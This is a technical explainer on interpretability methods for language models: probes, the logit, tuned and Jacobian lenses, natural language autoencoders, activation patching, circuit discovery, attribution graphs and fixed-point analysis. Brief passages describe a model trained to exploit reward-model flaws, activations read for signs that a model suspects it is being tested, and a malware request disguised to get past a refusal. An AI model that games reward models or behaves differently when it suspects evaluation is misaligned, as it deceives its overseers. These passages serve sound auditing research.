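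Critics question what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. It ranked worst by selectivity among the probes compared, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since an activation that clearly identifies the word makes any word-by-word labelling easier to learn, random or not.

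*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary labels needs a long description, so it scores badly even if its accuracy is high. Across ten probe settings, this measure was more stable than accuracy.

### Testing whether the network uses the information

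None of these checks shows that the network uses what the probe finds. In the example above, the next layer might read only the second entry of the activation. The probe would be just as accurate, but the number information in the first entry would not affect the output.

To test this, a researcher can remove the probe's direction from the activation and let the rest of the network run:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

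For the first held-out noun, this changes (2.2, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). A researcher can also alter the activation along w until the probe classifies it as singular, then check whether the model's next verb changes from "are" to "is". If the output changes as predicted, the direction probably influences it. Activation patching tests for influence in the same way, but replaces activations with ones copied from another run.

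Removing a feature's direction to see whether the output changes can mislead either way. If the output changes, the cause may be damage to other features whose directions overlap with the removed one because of superposition. If the output stays the same, the network may hold a second copy of the information in another direction, or a later layer may compensate for the loss.

### The logit lens

A researcher using a probe must also decide in advance what to look for. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, notes in its course material that every probe needs a predefined set of labels and that a probe's results may not reflect how the model performs its own task. The logit lens avoids labels by using the model's own output matrix.

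The model's prediction is softmax(W · norm(h_L)), where h_L is the state after the last layer L, norm is the final normalisation, W is the output matrix, with one row per token, and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a running sum, the final state is

h_L = hₗ + (everything the layers after l add).

If those later layers added nothing, the model's prediction would be

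softmax(W · norm(hₗ)).

This is the logit lens at layer l. It is named after logits, the scores before the softmax. Applying the formula at every layer shows how the highest-scoring tokens change with depth.

The formula assumes that a direction has the same meaning at layer l as at the final layer. Suppose the output matrix has the row (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome", and the state at a middle layer is (0, 1). The lens ranks "Rome" first. If the later layers then add (1, −1), the final state is (1, 0) and the model outputs "Paris". The middle layer may already have represented Paris, but in different coordinates.

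This problem is worst in early layers, which have the most computation between them and the output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows an example in which the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open language model. The logit lens also failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM, another open model.

### The tuned lens

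The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

softmax(W · norm(Aₗhₗ + cₗ)).

The matrix Aₗ can rotate or stretch the state, and the vector cₗ can shift it. In the example above, if the later layers always rotate states by a quarter turn clockwise, Aₗ can learn the same rotation and map (0, 1) to (1, 0). Researchers keep the model frozen and train each map on ordinary text without labels. They minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

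*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens's predictions were closer to the model's final output than the logit lens's were. The features that most influenced the tuned lens's output also influenced the model's output, which is some evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses.

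However, a map trained to predict the final answer may output that answer before the model has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and "Mars" never ranked first.

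In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, which leaves the activation unchanged, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector cₗ, which is the same for every input. A lens can therefore predict the next token better by favouring common tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a lens that shows concepts the model could put into words, even if it isn't about to do so. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes one activation and outputs a ranked list of tokens. It replaces the tuned lens's trained map with an average derivative:

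Jₗ = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂hₗ(t),

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ)).

The derivative is a matrix that describes how a small change in the state at token t affects the final state at token t′, which is t or a later token. The researchers averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts to separate a concept's general effect on the model's words from its particular role in any one prompt. If Jₗ is the identity, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

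On the Mars prompt, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments below them. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens recovered the most concepts in every set, although it was only slightly ahead of the logit lens in two. The tuned lens recovered the fewest, but the test doesn't suit it because it is trained to predict the output. It predicted the output best of the three, and the J-lens did so worst.

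The researchers then tested whether the directions affected the model's answers. Each token has its own direction at each layer, so they could measure how strongly an activation pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", then swap the two values without changing the rest of the activation. The swap changed the model's answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. In 50 similar prompts with random replacements, it produced the answer that matched the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

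The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers where each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept to compute the answer.

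The same method shows that a model doesn't always use information that can be read from it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in every task, so reading the lens alone would not have revealed which answers depended on it.

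They found something similar in probes. For 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate concept, they built a probe direction for that concept from average activations, then split it into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically explained only 10 to 15% of the probe direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, or 6% when they also held the relevant J-lens values fixed in later layers. Most of a probe direction may therefore have little effect on the answer.

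Information can be present in a model even when a lens readout is empty. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of limited length, it broke its lines at about the right column, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. The part of an activation that the J-lens can describe accounted for at most 10% of the variance anywhere in the network.

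The lens is also limited by its vocabulary. Each direction represents a single token, so "blackmail" appears only as "black", and a list containing "spider" and "legs" doesn't show how the two relate. The lens also applies a derivative to the whole activation, although a derivative describes the effect of small changes. In the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models but released the code. The explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

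### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in prose, which can express things a list of tokens can't. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt in which the activation replaces one token's vector, and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the activation reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the activation from that text alone.

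Training reduces the error ‖h − R(z)‖², where h is the activation, z is the text and R is the reconstructor. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. When they started training from unmodified copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first taught it to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explained 30 to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60 to 80%.

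Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee an accurate description. The two models could develop a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. A description can also help the reconstructor by summarising what the model has read, without revealing anything about what the model is computing. The descriptions sometimes quoted the input word for word.

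Stronger evidence comes from predictions the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user spoke Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

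The researchers also edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and some of the altered completions were clumsy. Replacing the activation outright had no effect in Opus 4.6.

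The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has read, and training didn't make these errors less frequent. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked against the text in this way, and the verbalizer is a language model that could infer something plausible from a few cues.

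This matters most when the descriptions suggest that a model suspects a test. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each Opus 4.6 response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as expected if the descriptions tracked real suspicion. But the rate was also 4% in ordinary coding sessions, and sampling more tokens would produce more flags, so the rates can help compare conditions but don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

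The method also takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing each activation then requires generating about 500 tokens, so describing every token is impractical for texts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens.

### One layer at a time

All of these tools except the logit lens must be fitted separately for each layer. An 80-layer model needs 80 probes for each property, or 80 maps for a tuned lens or J-lens. Training a natural language autoencoder takes so much compute that researchers usually train one for a single layer. For example, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* is a verbalizer for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B.

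The choice of layer can change the conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. Descriptions from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the reason for them.

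Reading every layer doesn't explain the computation between layers. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21 about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 near the end. The order matches the calculation, but the readouts don't identify the attention heads or neurons that doubled 21. Separately trained probes have the same limitation. If probes at layers 10 and 11 both detect a plural subject, layer 11 may have kept what layer 10 represented, rewritten it in another direction, or received it again from an earlier token.

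## Tracing circuits across layers

Probes and lenses show what a layer's activations represent, but not which components produced them. To find out, researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that carry out a given behaviour. They change one component's output during a run and measure how the network's answer changes. A deep network has too many connections to test by hand, so researchers have automated the search and, more recently, replaced parts of the network with simpler substitutes.

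### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives an example with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt again, replacing one component's output with its output from the clean run. If this raises the probability of "Paris" relative to "Rome", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

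Researchers often measure this with the logit difference (LD), which here is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The normalised effect is

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If patching one component raises the corrupted run's difference to 1, the effect is 3/6 = 0.5, so the component restores half of the gap between the two runs. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that the effect can fall outside 0 to 1. For example, it is negative for a component that works against the correct answer.

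The choice of measure affects how important a component appears. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, logit differences of −2, 1 and 4 would give "Paris" probabilities of 12%, 73% and 98%. A component that raised the logit difference from −2 to 1 would account for 71% of the change in probability, and one that raised it from 1 to 4 for only 29%, although both add 3 to the difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends including a measure that is roughly linear in the logits.

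The direction of the patch matters too. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components can supply the answer alone, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, and denoising only one does not restore it.

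### From components to connections

Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it. Path patching, a technique that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced, can test a single connection. Suppose an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention sublayer) in layer 4 adds a vector a to the residual stream, and a head in layer 9 receives the running sum x. The researcher gives the later head

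x − a_clean + a_corrupted

and gives every other component the original x. Any change in the answer must then come through that one connection, or edge. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) explains that testing edges can reveal how later heads build on the work of earlier ones.

Depth makes this expensive. Through the residual stream, a component can affect any later layer directly. With m components in each of L layers, a simplified count of the pairs in different layers is

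m²L(L − 1)/2.

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one feedforward sublayer, so m is 13 and there are 11,154 pairs. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the count, and with 24 layers there would be 46,644 pairs.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports 32,923 edges for GPT-2 small. Most of the difference comes from splitting each head's input into a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. If the prompt's initial vectors count as one more source, 31,320 edges lead to queries, keys and values, 1,014 to feedforward sublayers and 157 to the output. The remaining 432 connect each head to its own three inputs.

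### Automated search

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it swaps in the value from a corrupted run and measures the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the full model's. If the swap raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. With τ = 0.05, it would remove an edge that raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.12 and keep one that raises it from 0.12 to 0.20.

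One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. In another test, the model had to name the person who receives a gift. ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 in a circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. That run took eight minutes on one graphics processor because it didn't split the heads' inputs. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

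In the gift task, ACDC missed heads that push against the correct answer. At a much lower threshold, it kept 443 edges and recovered some of these heads, but it also kept many that weren't in the known circuit. When Conmy and colleagues tried to maximise the logit difference instead, some circuits reached differences above 15, compared with about 4 in the full model. These circuits favour the correct answer much more strongly than the model does, so they don't describe it accurately.

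ACDC can also miss backups. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC discards the one it tests first and keeps the second, because the second still works without the first. The result depends on the order of the tests. Self-repair by later layers can hide other parts of a circuit in a similar way.

The results also depend on what replaces the removed values. Conmy and colleagues tried both values from a corrupted prompt and zeros, and scored how well ACDC distinguished the edges of known circuits from other edges. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

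| Task | Corrupted values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a Python docstring | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Naming the recipient of a gift | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Calculating proportions | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Reversing a list | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Researchers had compiled the models for the last two tasks from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. The other circuits came from earlier manual work and may contain errors. A corrupted prompt can reveal only components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. Replacing a component's output with zeros removes everything it contributes, but *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, warns that this can produce activations unlike any the model normally encounters.

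Attribution patching is much faster than testing each edge. For a component or edge with value a and a measure M, such as the logit difference, it estimates the effect of a patch as

(a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂M/∂a.

According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The estimate is exact only if M changes linearly with a. Suppose M = ReLU(a), and a falls from 3 in the clean run to −5 in the corrupted run. The real change in M is −3, but the slope at 3 is 1, so the estimate is −8. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope at several points between the two runs. Here the slope is 1 over three-eighths of the interval and 0 over the rest, so averaging over enough points gives the correct answer, −8 × 3/8 = −3. EAP-IG is generally the strongest automated method on MIB, a benchmark for these methods.

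*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) cautions that linear estimates can miss important interactions between components. Edge pruning avoids these estimates by using gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, but it uses more memory. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that edge pruning found circuits in GPT-2 that were as faithful as those from ACDC or attribution patching, with less than half as many edges. Edge pruning has also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which is about 100 times larger than most automated methods can handle.

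### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Finding the right heads doesn't explain what they pass to each other, because one head or neuron may serve many unrelated purposes. Researchers therefore look for circuits made of features. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation h into a longer list of feature values f and then reconstructs the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

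Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. In a common version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ, where the second term keeps most features at zero. Increasing λ leaves fewer active features to interpret but usually makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

An autoencoder describes an activation, but not how the network computed it. If researchers train one autoencoder before a feedforward sublayer and another after it, the sublayer's nonlinear neurons lie between the two, so one feature's effect on another depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the neurons with sparse features trained to predict the sublayer's output from its input. If one transcoder feature adds a direction d to the residual stream, and a later feature takes the stream's inner product with a direction e, the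 direct connection between them has the fixed weight e · d.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer transcoder at Anthropic. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output of that layer and every later one. If aᵏ lists the feature values at layer k, the predicted feedforward output at layer l is

ŷˡ = Σₖ₌₁ˡ Wᵏ→ˡ aᵏ,

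where Wᵏ→ˡ converts those features into a contribution to layer l.

Cross-layer transcoders can shorten circuits considerably. As the residual stream grows, a model may have to repeat information in several layers to keep it prominent. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder represented them all with features in layer 1. The ordinary transcoders also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version didn't show this, so if the original model does it, the shorter path omits part of the computation.

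A cross-layer transcoder also needs many more weights for a deeper model. Each layer has one output matrix for itself and one for every later layer, which makes 78 matrices for 12 layers and 300 for 24. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter version and 3,844 for the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and training data in the second case.

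### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt contributed to one output token. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues first replace the feedforward sublayers with the cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the researchers add back its error at every layer and token as a fixed quantity. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

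This modified model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t),

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the total weight of the direct connections between them, including those through frozen attention. Suppose a feature that promotes the acronym "DAG" receives 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 from a feature for "Digital", 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 from one for "Analytics", and 0.3 from an error term. Its input is 2.1, of which one-seventh has no explanation.

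Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove the least influential ones. They take the size of each edge without its sign and rescale these sizes so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, the influence along all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A² covers paths with two edges, A³ covers paths with three, and so on. The researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so they group related features by hand.

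### Anthropic's results

The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku had two main kinds of path. One estimated the size of the sum. The other handled the last digits, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promoted answers ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit but added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. These results support the idea of separate paths but don't confirm every detail.

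The researchers tested how well the transcoder could replace the original computation by running it without error terms or frozen attention. The largest version for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies are therefore selected successes and don't represent the method's typical results.

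Anthropic later released tools for building these graphs and used them to study multi-step reasoning in the small open models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a site for sharing interpretability results.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A graph is faithful if the original model uses the mechanism that the graph describes. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features in the original model. Comparing outputs would not have been enough, because the error terms guarantee a match on the chosen prompt. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings are identical, so the graphs were fairly good at identifying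 which features mattered most.

The substitutes were worse at predicting effects many layers later. When the researchers made the same change to both the original and the modified model, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The differences grew over subsequent layers, especially in magnitude. Small errors can compound, so if a substitute overstated every layer's response by 10%, a change would be about 2.6 times too large after ten layers.

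Some of the successful interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers held attention fixed, which made a feature's direct effect on the next feature in the graph almost certain to match the prediction, so only effects further along the path tested the graph. They also often had to reverse features or push them to several times their normal values, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

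Completeness measures how much of the computation the features account for. *Circuit Tracing* uses two scores for this. The first is the share of important nodes' input that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces all the way back to the prompt. For one prompt about patent examiners, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on the first and 0.61 on the second, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score falls faster along long paths. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, they account for only 51% of a three-step path.

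The method can fail on unusual prompts. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms. The graph contained features related to refusing but couldn't show what had activated them.

The most serious gap is that the graph does not explain why attention draws on particular words. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" because attention finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the next word. The graph shows that information moved from "Sally" to the end of the passage, but not why attention drew on that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

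The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a feature's absence can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline to answer questions, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered, an analyst has to know which features would otherwise have been active. Comparing a famous name with an invented one can reveal these features, but the analyst must already suspect the mechanism.

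Ameisen and colleagues respond that the graphs are useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers can then test in the original model. This reasonably defends the individual mechanisms they confirmed, but it wouldn't justify using a graph to certify that a model has no hidden mechanism, since one could lie in the error terms, the attention patterns or the features that pruning removed.

### Sparse weight decomposition

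Another approach is to simplify the weights directly instead of training a transcoder to imitate them. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W as the product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. For an input h written as a row, each unit i between them computes one number,

zᵢ = hAᵢ,

where Aᵢ is a column of A, and then adds zᵢBᵢ to the output, where Bᵢ is a row of B. Because most entries are zero, each unit connects to relatively few inputs and outputs. The method works on attention matrices as well as feedforward ones.

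They tested circuits in two ways. To test sufficiency, they kept the chosen units active, held all others at their average values, and measured what fraction of the model's preference for the correct answer remained. To test necessity, they held only the chosen units at their averages and measured how far the preference fell. If the full preference is 4.0, a circuit that retains 3.2 has a sufficiency of 0.8. If the preference falls to 1.0 without the circuit, the necessity drop is 3.0.

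When Yan and colleagues replaced one feedforward matrix in GPT-2 small, their circuits matched the sufficiency and necessity of transcoder circuits with fewer connections on all four tasks. Building the replacement took less than 1% as much data as building the transcoder. The circuits still needed fewer connections when units were set to zero instead of their averages, which partly answers the concern about the choice of ablation. The pattern was broadly similar in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Exact factorisations with dense matrices needed more connections, which suggests that the benefit comes from sparsity and not simply from splitting a matrix in two.

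Errors still accumulated when all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 small were replaced, resulting in a prediction loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a comparable model trained with sparse weights from the start. This extra training raised the typical probability given to the correct next token from about 2.0% to 3.2%.

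That extra training makes the result harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues measured each circuit against its own replacement model, so a good score doesn't prove that the original GPT-2 computes the answer in the same way. The circuits' units also aren't always independent or easy to label. Of six prominent units in the circuit for choosing a later year, four seemed to relate to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax and names.

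The method offers a way to study how a model forms its attention patterns. In one head of GPT-2 small, the sparse version closely reproduced the original attention pattern. Removing a single query unit changed one attention probability by as much as 0.775 and shifted attention sharply towards the first token. This is only one head, but it shows a kind of cause that attribution graphs with frozen attention can't identify.

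### Circuits in looped models

ACDC works backwards from the output, so it needs a graph with no cycles. A looped transformer drawn with one node per layer has a cycle, which an analyst removes by unrolling the loop and drawing every component once for each pass. A head in Huginn's core then appears 16 times in a run with 16 passes. The analyst has to patch each copy separately, and later passes may compensate for the change.

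Searching an unrolled model also takes as much work as searching a plain model with that many layers. If GPT-2 small ran all its layers twice, it would have as many cross-layer pairs as the 24-layer model in the count above. If GLM-5.4 keeps all 78 layers of GLM-5, repeating 28 of them increases the number of layer pairs from 3,003 to 5,565.

Treating all the copies as one component would save work but could give the wrong result. Suppose a head raises the correct answer's score by 2 on the first pass and lowers it by 2 on the second. Ablating both copies together might show no effect, even though each matters. Conmy and colleagues had a similar problem with token positions. A head in a small model of Python code had different functions at different positions, but their graph had only one node for the head, so ACDC couldn't distinguish those functions.

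Shared weights could still reduce the compute that feature-based methods need. A feedforward sublayer computes the same function on every pass, so a single transcoder might work for all passes if its training data included activations from each one. But an attribution graph would need a separate node for each feature on each pass, and the transcoder's errors could accumulate across passes.

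## Fixed points and stability in recurrent networks

Dynamical analysis treats a whole pass through a looped model as one function F, which turns the current state into the next one, and studies where the state ends up as the model applies F repeatedly. This avoids drawing a separate copy of every component for each pass, as circuit tracing requires. Researchers first used the method on recurrent networks that process sequences, where F is one step along the sequence.

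### Fixed points and eigenvalues

The analyst starts by looking for fixed points, the states for which F(x) = x, and then works out what happens to states near them. Consider a network whose state is a single number and whose update is

F(x) = tanh(2x),

where tanh is a nonlinear function that keeps every output between −1 and 1. This network has three fixed points, at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. If the state differs from a fixed point x* by a small amount δ, then

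F(x* + δ) ≈ x* + F′(x*)δ,

so each step multiplies the difference by the slope F′(x*). This straight-line approximation is the linearisation of F. The slope is 2 at the middle fixed point, so nearby states move away from it. At the outer two it is about 0.17, so nearby states approach them quickly. Starting from 0.1, the network produces 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95. Starting from −0.1, it produces the same numbers with minus signs. The final state preserves the sign of the starting value and nothing else, so the network can store one bit.

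In a larger network, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, which gives the effect of a small change in each entry of the state on each entry of the next state. Like the slope, each of its eigenvalues is the factor by which a step multiplies a difference, but only along a particular direction. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation.

| Eigenvalue | What happens to a small difference | Size after 10 steps |
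|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Decays quickly | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | Decays slowly | 90% |
| 1 | Persists | 100% |
| −0.9 | Decays, changing sign at every step | 35% |
| 0.9 (cos 45° ± i sin 45°) | Spirals inwards, turning once every 8 steps | 35% |
| 1.1 | Grows | 259% |

A fixed point attracts all nearby states if the Jacobian's spectral radius there is below 1. A state's distance from the fixed point may still grow at first. For example, a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, but it maps the displacement (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. The spectral radius also can't be used to predict the behaviour of states far from the fixed point, because the linearisation fails there.

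### Networks that process sequences

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, made this a standard way to study trained recurrent networks. Simply running a network reveals only the fixed points that attract. To find the others, they started from many states and used numerical optimisation to reduce the speed of the dynamics, which for a step-by-step network amounts to minimising

q(x) = ½‖F(x) − x‖².

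A state with q = 0 is a fixed point. A state where q is small but not zero is a slow point, and the network may stay near it long enough for the linearisation to be useful.

One of their networks received occasional positive or negative pulses on three input lines and had to output the sign of the latest pulse on each. They found eight attracting fixed points, one for each combination of three signs. Saddle points, which attract along most directions and repel along at least one, lay between them. A pulse pushed the state past a saddle point and towards a different attracting fixed point. The fixed points explained this network well because its input was zero most of the time, so F usually stayed the same from step to step. When a network reads ordinary text, every token changes F, and the state may never have time to settle.

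A researcher can describe the whole computation of some networks as a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them after each input symbol. An automaton that checks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s needs two states. It switches between them at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) builds such an automaton with L*, an algorithm that learns from the answers to two kinds of question, whether a particular string belongs to a language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the network answers the first. For the second, the method compares the proposed automaton with a rough division of the network's hidden states into regions. When the two classify a string differently, it runs the network on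 that string, then either corrects the automaton or divides the regions more finely. The comparison also exposed strings that networks with perfect test scores classified wrongly. However, an exact automaton exists only if the network's behaviour needs finitely many states, and the method becomes slow when there are many symbols, as in a language model's vocabulary.

### Where looped language models settle

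A looped transformer suits fixed-point analysis better than a network that moves along a text, because its input text stays the same from pass to pass. Blayney and colleagues studied four such models: Huginn, the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro, a version of Llama 3.2 1B that other researchers had retrofitted with a loop, and the 770-million-parameter version of Parcae, which Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) introduced in a paper of the same name. Most measurements used 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Each text included a worked solution, so the experiments recorded how the models process a solution rather than how they produce one.

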